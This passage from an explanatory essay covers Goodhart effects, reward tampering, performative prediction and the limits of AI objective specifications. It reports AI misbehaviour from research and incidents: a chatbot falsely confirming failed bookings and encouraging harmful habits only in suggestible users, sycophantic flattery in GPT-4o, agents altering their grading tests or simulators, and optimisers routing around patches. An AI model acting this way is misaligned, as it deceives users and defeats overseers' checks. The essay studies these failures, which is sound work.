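The conclusion of this thought experiment holds only if the system can carry out such plans, treats the literal criterion as its final goal and keeps optimising with nothing to stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems support the claim that such a system would sacrifice anything its goal omitted if doing so raised its score, but they do not show that developers will build one.

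## How acting on the measurement changes people and the world

The eye clinic that cut its follow-up appointments really did see more new patients. But an optimiser can also raise a score without producing more of what the score measures, by acting on the measurement itself. A school test shows the difference. Teaching affects what pupils know, their knowledge affects the answers they mark, and the marked answers determine the score:

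teaching → knowledge → marked answers → score

Changing one step in a causal chain affects only the steps after it. Better teaching changes what pupils know, the answers they give and their score. A teacher who rubs out wrong answers and fills in correct ones changes the answers and the score, but the pupils know no more than before. An official who edits the results file changes only the score. The score can be the same in all three cases, so you can't tell from the score alone how somebody raised it.

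Manheim and Garrabrant call the second and third cases *intermediary intervention* and *metric manipulation*. Both are forms of causal Goodhart, in which the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. If the teacher gives every pupil full marks, the scores no longer provide information about what the pupils know.

More subtly, a measure can stop predicting a goal when both depend on a shared cause and an intervention makes that cause the same for everyone. Suppose pupils' scores on two tests each depend on general test-taking skill and on knowledge of that test's subject. If skill and the two kinds of knowledge vary equally and independently, the correlation between the scores is 0.5. If a school then coaches every pupil to the same high level of test-taking skill, both scores rise, but the correlation falls to zero because differences in skill were the only reason the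 scores were correlated. The coaching may have been worthwhile, but the school can no longer use one test to predict the other.

Causal Goodhart doesn't require ignorance or error. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to site windmills. Building many of them in one area slows the wind there, so the model is no longer accurate.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Before the bounty, nobody bred cobras, so the number of dead ones depended on how many wild ones people killed. Breeding could also raise that number, but it had stayed constant at zero until the bounty gave people a reason to start.

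The second party can also exploit the measure's errors without changing the incentive. Suppose a city hires the contractors who score highest on a form, and a broker who wants friends to get the work supplies a list of 100 equally good firms. Fifty belong to friends whose paperwork earns them ten points too many, and fifty belong to strangers whose paperwork earns them ten too few. The list looks balanced, yet the city will hire only friends. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this mechanism in symbols. The broker chooses firms so that friendship correlates with the form's error, and the city then selects friends by selecting high scores.

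### Fooling or altering the sensor

A system can act on the measurement without touching any equipment, as a simulated robot hand did when it only seemed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand's reward model learned from a person's choices between pairs of short video clips. The person was meant to see a real grasp in the video and judge it, and the reward was meant to follow from that judgement. Instead, the hand positioned itself between the camera and the object, which produced a similar picture without a grasp.

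The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. For that task, the evaluators could then tell from the picture whether the robot was grasping the object. The reward still depended on what looked right to them, so they could be misled in a different way on another task. The method otherwise worked well, and about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

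*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines a related danger, *reward tampering*, as inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward. The definition excludes ordinary gaming of the reward function, so the boat that circled the lagoon was not tampering, because it collected its points under the game's own rules.

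Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that rule. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the rule alone but corrupts the information the rule receives. The hovering hand is closest to input tampering, since it gave the evaluators a misleading picture.

In one example, a grid contains one diamond and three rocks. At each step, the agent's reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so it can earn at most 1 per step. If the agent could reach the computer that stores this rule and reverse the signs, three rocks in the goal area would earn it 3 per step. Over a long enough run, it would collect nearly three times as much reward by altering the rule and then doing the opposite of the task.

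To find out where an agent could have an incentive to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what affects what. Influencing something can help the agent earn reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A designer can therefore rule out the incentive if there is no such path, but finding one doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the diagram does not show the size or direction of the effects.

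Even a simulation that seems sealed may let an agent tamper with its score. In some versions of a Super Mario game, a bug lets players run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Similarly, in experiments in the 1950s, rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a button to stimulate themselves and neglected food and sleep. Everitt and colleagues thought the learning agents of their time mostly could not tamper seriously, though coding agents have since altered the tests that grade them.

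### Teachers who changed the answers

When a score affects people's careers, they too have a reason to act on the measurement. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) estimated how often teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools cheated on a standardised test. They had every pupil's answer to every question for grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000, but they could not see the answer sheets, so they had no record of erasures.

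Their method combines two signs of cheating. Cheating should produce an unusually large rise in a class's scores, followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, because the pupils had not learned as much as their scores implied. It should also leave odd patterns in the answers, such as identical blocks of correct answers from many pupils, or pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

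Either sign can occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many classrooms showed both and subtracted the number they would expect without cheating:

cheating classrooms ≥ classrooms with both signs − (all classrooms × *S* × *A*).

Here *S* is the share of honest classrooms with large score swings and *A* is the share with odd answers. Suppose both are 5 percent and there are 1,000 classrooms. We would expect 2.5 classrooms to show both signs by chance alone, so if 20 do, at least 17 or so probably cheated.

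Jacob and Levitt could not observe *S* and *A* because they did not know which classrooms were honest. They estimated *S* from classrooms whose answers were only slightly unusual, and *A* from those whose score swings were only slightly unusual, since few of these classrooms were likely to have cheated. This assumes that the two signs are related in the same way at the extremes as elsewhere in honest classrooms. Across most of the range, the two signs were almost unrelated, but large swings were far more common in the classrooms with the most suspicious answers.

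They concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year, or about 200 classrooms. To test the method, they altered answers themselves and tried to detect the changes. When they corrected six answers for half the pupils in a class, they caught more than half of the crude alterations and over a third of the more careful ones. They caught fewer than 4 percent of the crudest alterations when they corrected three answers for a quarter of the class. The method found no cheating in artificial classrooms of randomly chosen pupils.

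Cheating rose with the pressure to score well. From 1996, Chicago schools with too few pupils at the national norm in reading went on probation, and low-scoring pupils in some grades no longer moved up automatically. In classrooms one standard deviation below the average, the probation policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy by about 0.65, compared with a baseline of 1.1 percent. Average and high-achieving classrooms showed no increase. Jacob and Levitt also calculated that the extra cheating was too rare to explain much of the rise in the city's average scores.

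Jacob and Levitt then tested their suspicions by helping city officials choose 117 classrooms for a retest, described in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). The retest took place a few weeks after the spring 2002 exam, and specially trained staff guarded the answer sheets. In reading, the classrooms they thought most likely to have cheated lost an average of 16.2 points, more than a typical year's gain of about 15. Randomly chosen classrooms lost 2.3 points across reading and mathematics. Classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers made a further small gain in reading.

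Those comparisons matter because pupils knew the retest would not count and might not have tried as hard. If low effort had caused the losses, the other classrooms should have lost about as much. The results in mathematics were similar but less clear. Classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers lost 3.3 points, while classrooms suspected of cheating lost more than 10.

The retest worked because it measured the same knowledge in a way the teachers had not influenced. No such check is available when the optimiser has changed the knowledge, habits or preferences being measured.

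### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when acting on it influences the outcome it is about. In their theory, the world a model faces depends on the model, rather than being fixed as is usually assumed. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ, and the model's *performative risk* is its average error on D(θ).

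Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, so each new model fits data that the previous model helped to shape. If retraining eventually stops changing the model, that model is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best available for the data it generates. It may still not be *performatively optimal*, which means having the lowest performative risk of all models.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which one can also read as an outcome for two equally large groups of people. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θ for the first group and ½ − θ for the second. The true probabilities are ½ + μ + εθ and ½ − μ − εθ, where μ is the difference that exists without the model and ε is the strength of the model's influence. With μ and ε both at 0.2, the results for the first group are as follows:

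| Model | θ | Predicted | Actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves θ from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. The predictions are then exactly right, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that the model has widened the gap between the groups.

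The optimal model is less well calibrated, predicting 83 percent for a group whose actual rate is 77 percent. Its error is still lower because the exaggerated prediction pushes the outcomes further from 50 percent. This makes them less uncertain, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A designer who wanted accurate predictions and asked for the lowest error would get this model.

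Retraining is sure to settle on a stable model only under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem requires the error measure to be smooth and strongly convex, and a small change in the model to have only a small effect on the data. Under similar conditions, every stable model is also close to the optimal one. Without them, a stable model can be far from optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk, which is the error a model makes on the data that results from its own use.

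Good predictions are also weak evidence that a model hasn't affected the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

### When an algorithm makes its users more predictable

A content recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the change in users *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Such a shift can alter who uses the service or what each person clicks on.

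Suppose a news site correctly predicts the clicks of its 500 partisan readers 90 percent of the time and those of its 500 moderate readers 60 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent. If its recommendations drive away half the moderates, accuracy rises to 80 percent, although the site is no better at predicting either group's clicks. With one prediction per reader, the number of correct predictions falls from 750 to 600.

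Whether a system learns to improve its score by changing what it predicts depends on how developers train it as well as on the metric. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step. This raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25 immediately but could reduce it by more later. Ordinary training, which adjusted the program only to reduce its current error, almost never found this strategy.

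The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs then often learned to make the false prediction, even though the metric had not changed. A copy that had made its own future easier scored better in later comparisons, so it was more likely to be copied. A developer could therefore introduce the problem with what looked like a routine improvement in training.

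In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster than ordinary training did. This extra shift appeared only among programs with an accuracy above 60 percent. Among weaker programs, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. The researchers built the simulation so that seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, so the experiment shows how an algorithm might exploit this effect but doesn't measure its strength in real readers. To keep programs from benefiting from their own influence, the researchers moved them between separate groups of users, which worked in the small tests but failed in the recommender.

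#### Looking further ahead

Recommenders that plan for long-term engagement have a more direct incentive to change people. Suppose a user watches gardening videos for six minutes a visit. The same user would watch conspiracy videos for only three minutes at first, but for a minute longer on each later visit, up to a limit of twelve. A system that maximises today's viewing shows gardening. The two options' total viewing times would be equal after seven visits, and after twenty, gardening would yield 120 minutes and conspiracy videos 195. A system that plans twenty visits ahead therefore does better by changing the user's taste.

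Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this incentive with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed the preferences of a whole group of users towards the same point. A short-sighted recommender did so too, but less strongly. A recommender can therefore influence users without planning ahead, though planning ahead gives it an incentive to influence them.

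For comparison, Carroll and colleagues estimated how users' preferences would change if they saw random recommendations. They called these changes *natural preference shifts*, and scored each recommender on how well the items it led users to choose would suit the preferences those users would have developed naturally. On this measure, the long-term recommender did 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 percent worse than one trained with a penalty for departing from natural shifts. The penalised system still generated engagement.

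These results depend on a model of how people's tastes change, which the researchers took from earlier work. The simulations show that the incentive exists if tastes change as the model assumes, but they are not evidence that any particular platform has changed its users. The researchers wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders influence preferences in undesirable ways.

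### Training on users' approval

Training chatbots to earn users' approval creates a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been safety-trained and at first behaved well in almost all their tests, but within a few rounds of training it learned harmful ways to earn approval.

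In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

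In one experiment, users in therapy-like conversations with a chatbot wanted to do something harmful. Most rated honest advice highly, but a minority gave good ratings only when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when this minority was 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them.

If honest advice pleases 98 users out of 100 and encouragement pleases the other 2, only a model that tells the two groups apart can please everyone. This behaviour is also hard to detect, because it won't show up in a test that lacks the cues identifying the minority. When the minority was 2 percent of users, the model scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

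Some of the countermeasures led to other problems. When Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer them away from booking, which the second model was less likely to flag. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

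Language models played all the users, and the researchers deliberately made some of them exploitable. The experiments therefore show what training can find when a few such users exist, but they don't measure how many real people are like them. The researchers thought the setting in which users tried harmful things was unrealistic. They also found no significant increase in harm when they trained on conversations of up to ten steps, and attributed this to unstable training.

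#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a related problem appeared in a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

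OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

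The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The new model also seemed popular in a trial with a small number of users, but a trial that measures whether users like a model cannot show that it has learned to please them too much. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and the company overruled them because of the positive results.

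This case is stronger evidence than a simulation because it involved a real product and real users, though it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, several things had changed at once, and the company did not report the effect of removing the rating signal alone. The episode also did not show that the model had changed what people wanted, since the update may only have appealed to a liking for agreement that many users already had.

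### What scale adds

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the failure. At that scale, a harm too rare to show up in a trial can still affect many people. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users would probably include no cases, but a full release would harm about 5,000 people.

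Errors also become more alike when one model advises many people. A thousand human advisers may each give some bad advice, but they tend to err in different directions, and their clients can compare the advice they received. A single model gives the same slant to everyone who asks a similar question, so a bias too weak to notice in one conversation could shift the average opinion of a large population.

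The system's effects also become its future data. A recommender changes what people watch, developers train the next version on what they watched, and the new version takes the changed tastes as given. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical example of how such data can mislead. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk than others because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that gave these patients less care because their predicted risk was low would remove the reason it was low.

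That error would show up in later records as more patients with asthma fell seriously ill, but the bank's error would not, because higher interest rates would cause the defaults that seemed to justify them. Data from the system's own users cannot show whether the higher rates caused the defaults. The bank would have to know what happens to similar customers who receive a lower rate.

### When changing people is not a failure

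Teachers, doctors and friends change what people want, often for the better, so a rule against influencing preferences would forbid much that is valuable. Krueger and colleagues accept this. Their example of a desirable shift comes from a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, the collisions it predicts do not happen, as its designers intend.

When a person's preferences change, it is hard to decide whether the earlier or later ones should count. Someone who dislikes practising the piano may take lessons for a year and come to love it, so the lessons were unwelcome by their earlier preferences but valuable by their later ones. Using the earlier preferences would rule out most education, while using the later ones would approve of an app that turned its users into contented gambling addicts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight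 ways of defining a system's objective when preferences can change. Each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts have the second fault. Their measure penalises any large departure from what random recommendations would have produced, whether the user has come to like opera or become addicted to outrage. They present it as a way to flag changes for investigation and concede that it will penalise some harmless systems.

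It may be easier to judge how the influence works than where it leads. Krueger and colleagues exempt changes that result from good arguments or evidence. A good teacher would say something different if the facts changed, whereas a manipulator says whatever gets the desired reaction. The booking assistant asked one user whether they really wanted to go to New York "with this weather". That would be fair advice from someone worried about the weather, but training had reinforced the question because it avoided the bad rating that followed an admitted error. It would have served that purpose in any weather.

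A related test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew what was behind it. A doctor can tell a patient, "I am showing you these figures because I think they should change your mind," and the figures remain just as persuasive. The booking assistant's question would have no influence on a user who knew about the failed booking.

Researchers can test for some kinds of manipulation directly. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbot two users who differed only in character, and it encouraged the suggestible user's harmful habit but advised the independent user properly. This is evidence of manipulation because the substance of the advice changed with how easily the user could be led, although the facts about the habit were the same. Tailoring alone would not prove manipulation, since a teacher also explains things differently to different pupils.

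Neither test is complete. Small children learn a great deal before they can assess reasons, and a person's later approval may itself result from the influence. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first. A news recommender with an incentive to preserve preferences would gain by hiding an article whose evidence might change a reader's mind.

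## How much a safe specification would have to say

Most of the failures described so far look easy to fix once somebody has seen them. A game designer can stop the three targets from reappearing, and a health department can add follow-up appointments to a waiting-time target. Whether people can keep closing loopholes until none are left depends on how many there are, whether people notice them in time, and how much they would have to write down to exclude them all.

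### Closing loopholes one at a time

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the difficulty with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that has no mind, understands no language, and resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the goal of getting her far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which meets the goal. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

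The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any outcome in which the user presses it scores very badly. This makes the user unlikely to press the button, even if they have reason to. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

A human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, so "get my mother out" sounds like a safer request than it is. The user objects to the explosion because they value their mother's life. They also value her health, her peace of mind and, to a lesser degree, the family dog. A list of forbidden events covers only particular outcomes that these values rule out, and omits the values themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", which he takes to be finite but large. In a note added in May 2024, he says his point concerns how much information a system's goals would have to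 contain. He was not claiming that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

A weak device would need a much shorter wish, because it can bring about fewer harmful outcomes. Yudkowsky treats weak genies as a separate case.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why patches may keep failing as a system becomes more capable. Suppose a system searches for the plan with the highest score, and its designers penalise that plan. The system then moves to the best plan that the penalty does not cover. The new plan is often very similar to the old one, because whatever made the old plan score well tends to make similar plans score well.

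Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine, then to researching drugs not on the prohibited list. When the programmers penalise all forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to drug people, then to pay others to do it, then to advertise heroin to volunteers. After one more patch it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. Later, when the programmers can no longer modify it, it discovers it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

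If 1,000 harmful plans score higher than the best acceptable one, and each patch removes one of them, the first 999 patches change only which harm occurs. The number of patches already made is a poor guide to how many are still needed. If the system behaves well after a patch, that may be only because it has not yet found the next exploit.

The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiments made a similar switch when a filter blocked its false confirmations. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes how an older program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, several times found a nearby strategy after the rules of a naval wargame changed.

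#### When patching works

Arbital lists three conditions for the problem to recur. The system must choose plans by their results or by some similar search, the range of possible plans must be too complicated for people to check completely, and the designers must lack an exact definition of success. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the central square can check that no other square has the same effect. Chess is too complicated for that, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a chess program does not need a growing list of forbidden moves.

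A patch can also cover a whole category of plans. One commenter on the article argues that reasonable developers would not build a system that maximises something and then add penalties for bad methods, because that is obviously hopeless. On this view, the problem counts against that design rather than against AI systems in general. Arbital itself recommends approving a limited set of strategies instead of banning bad ones from an unlimited set.

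A system might also be able to learn from a few example patches what other patches people would want. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* treats this as an open question, because the system might instead learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

#### One wrong answer in a million

A specification can be almost entirely accurate and still be disastrous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. If the agent's values match on the first three but it values the crash at 1, it will cause the crash when it optimises fully. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can rank the worst setting first.

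A safe specification must also weigh everything that matters correctly, because listing it all only avoids the omissions discussed earlier. In another of their examples, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective weighs them wrongly, the agent may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want.

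### A minimum number of bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. If their assumptions hold, their answer applies to every proxy, whether written by hand or trained on human judgements.

An *outcome* in their model is a complete record of what happens, such as every message and sensor reading that a system will receive. The true reward *r*\* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can judge outcomes by it but cannot write it all down. The *proxy reward* *r̂* also scores outcomes. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. The agent knows exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

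Marklund and colleagues define safety by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

- An **uninformed policy** contains no information about the world or the true reward. The best expected true reward from such a policy is the *contemporary value*, V₀.
- An **uninformed reward** contains no such information either, but an agent with full knowledge of the world optimises it. The best expected true reward this can achieve is the *primordial value*, V̄, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result.

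They illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there if an untrained neural network controls its joints. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. The danger therefore comes from competence directed at an arbitrary goal, since incompetence is fairly safe. They call any performance below the *safety threshold*, V†, catastrophic, and this threshold can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀.

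Whether "catastrophic" is the right word depends on how bad the lower reference point is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy based an earlier definition on a competent agent with an unrelated goal. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they criticise that definition because it relied on facts about what such an agent would achieve. They now use the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, this could be a world of randomly placed blocks where a city used to be. The change affects what should count as a catastrophe, but not the mathematics of the earlier theorems.

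#### Theorem 1

The *mutual information* I(*r*\*; *r̂*) measures how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. If the designer conveys their preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least this many bits.

An outcome's *expected attainability* is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the worlds the designer considers possible. Let *p* be the highest expected attainability of any outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

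I(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here KL(*a* ‖ *b*) is the KL divergence, now measured in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities *a* and *b*.

A proxy must contain a certain amount of information for each of at least 1/*p* contingencies. If it has fewer bits than this, expected performance falls below the threshold. The theorem does not show that a proxy with enough bits is safe, because the bits may be the wrong ones.

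The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the range of results the agent can achieve gives no information about what people value.

#### Why it holds

A toy case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has a 1 percent chance of being safe. A safe outcome is worth 1, and any other is worth 0. The outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups. Only one group will be attainable, but the designer has to choose a proxy before anyone knows which one.

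The agent then learns which group is attainable and picks the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. To guarantee safety, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in every group. Only one outcome in 100 is safe, so picking one out takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify them in another, so the total is about 6,600 bits. If the designer needs a safe outcome only half the time, the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits per group, or 2,300 in all.

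Marklund and colleagues also assume in this case that policies are safe more often than outcomes are, so a random policy does better than full optimisation of a random reward. The example therefore assumes that competence is dangerous, and the theorem shows how much information it takes to overcome that danger.

### The electricity grid

Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both parts of the proxy improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

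The utility company could forbid both tricks. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable. But they claim that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

How many bits the company would need depends mainly on attainability. If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the KL factor is

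0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.

| Highest expected attainability | Minimum information | Size as a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23 bits | 3 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

The one-in-a-million figure is about the size of a short novel as plain text, which is feasible, but the one-in-a-trillion figure is far more than any team could write. Changing the baseline makes much less difference, since reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the KL factor only from 2.3 to 5.6 bits.

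Marklund and colleagues reach a far higher total. They suppose that each outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs that might take terabytes to specify, and that the agent might need a list of millions or billions of safe outcomes. But the designer only has to say enough to pick out a safe record, not describe it in full. If one record in 100 is safe, this takes fewer than seven bits, however long the records are. With the threshold at 0.5, the KL factor grows by only about 1.7 bits each time the baseline becomes ten times smaller, so it reaches terabytes only if safe records are almost inconceivably rare. Marklund and colleagues did not measure either quantity for a real system, so their totals are illustrations of the theorem, not estimates.

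### Do the assumptions hold?

#### Similar outcomes

Theorem 1 treats the value of each outcome as unrelated to the value of any other. Even if two futures for the grid differed only in a single log entry, knowing that one was good would not help a designer judge the other. Real preferences follow patterns. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others, and a designer can express that in a sentence.

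Theorem 2 partly relaxes the assumption. Outcomes are divided into known cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the highest expected attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the agent's chance of bringing about some outcome in it.

This can greatly change the answer. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others, and each cell contains ten million outcomes. The chance that a given cell contains at least one attainable outcome is then over 99.99 percent, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits.

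Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to help this much. They consider a world without chance in which an agent that can reach one outcome in a cell of similar outcomes can reach them all. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound does not shrink. This assumption is plausible for obstacles such as a grid without the capacity to get through a cold winter without power cuts, since every version of such a winter is then out of reach. It is less plausible for details such as the timing of a repair, where an agent that cannot manage one version can often manage another. The size of the bound therefore depends on how finely people's values divide the possible futures into cells and how reliably an agent could reach the best-placed cell. The theorem does not determine either of these.

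#### Clues in the world

The assumption that attainable results give no clue to people's values is also doubtful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that the state of the world reveals preferences. People have spent a long time changing their surroundings to suit themselves, and they evolved to need the oxygen that was already in the air. An agent that finds a working grid with protective shutdowns could infer that somebody wanted the shutdowns, even if its specification does not mention them.

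#### A proxy that never changes

The designer in the model must also finish the proxy before the agent learns about the world. In the toy case, a designer who waited until the attainable group was known would need a safe outcome for only that group, so the same standard of safety would take 2.3 bits instead of 2,300.

Some current training resembles the fixed case. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a trained reward model is a fixed record of people's judgements, which cannot reflect changes in their values until developers retrain it. Marklund and colleagues agree that updating the proxy should help. A designer could correct the agent as it acts, the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. Their theorems do not show how much safety this would add. The added safety would also depend on the agent asking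 before it did anything irreversible and not influencing the answers.

#### An agent that fully maximises

The agent in Theorems 1 and 2 knows the world perfectly and always finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, which no real system does. Developers often stop training early and deploy the system without further learning. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective, but leave open whether it might behave as if it were. The theorems also exclude objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do.

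### Could existing text supply the bits?

The designer does not have to write all the information personally. Large language models train on trillions of words, or tens of terabytes of text, much of which describes what people want, fear, praise and regret. Even the 290 gigabytes in the last row of the table would be a small fraction of that text.

The size of the text does not show how much information about preferences it contains, because much of it is repetitive or about other things. The proxy must also be able to store the information. A reward model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 1.6 trillion bits, less than the 2.3 trillion required in the one-in-a-trillion case.

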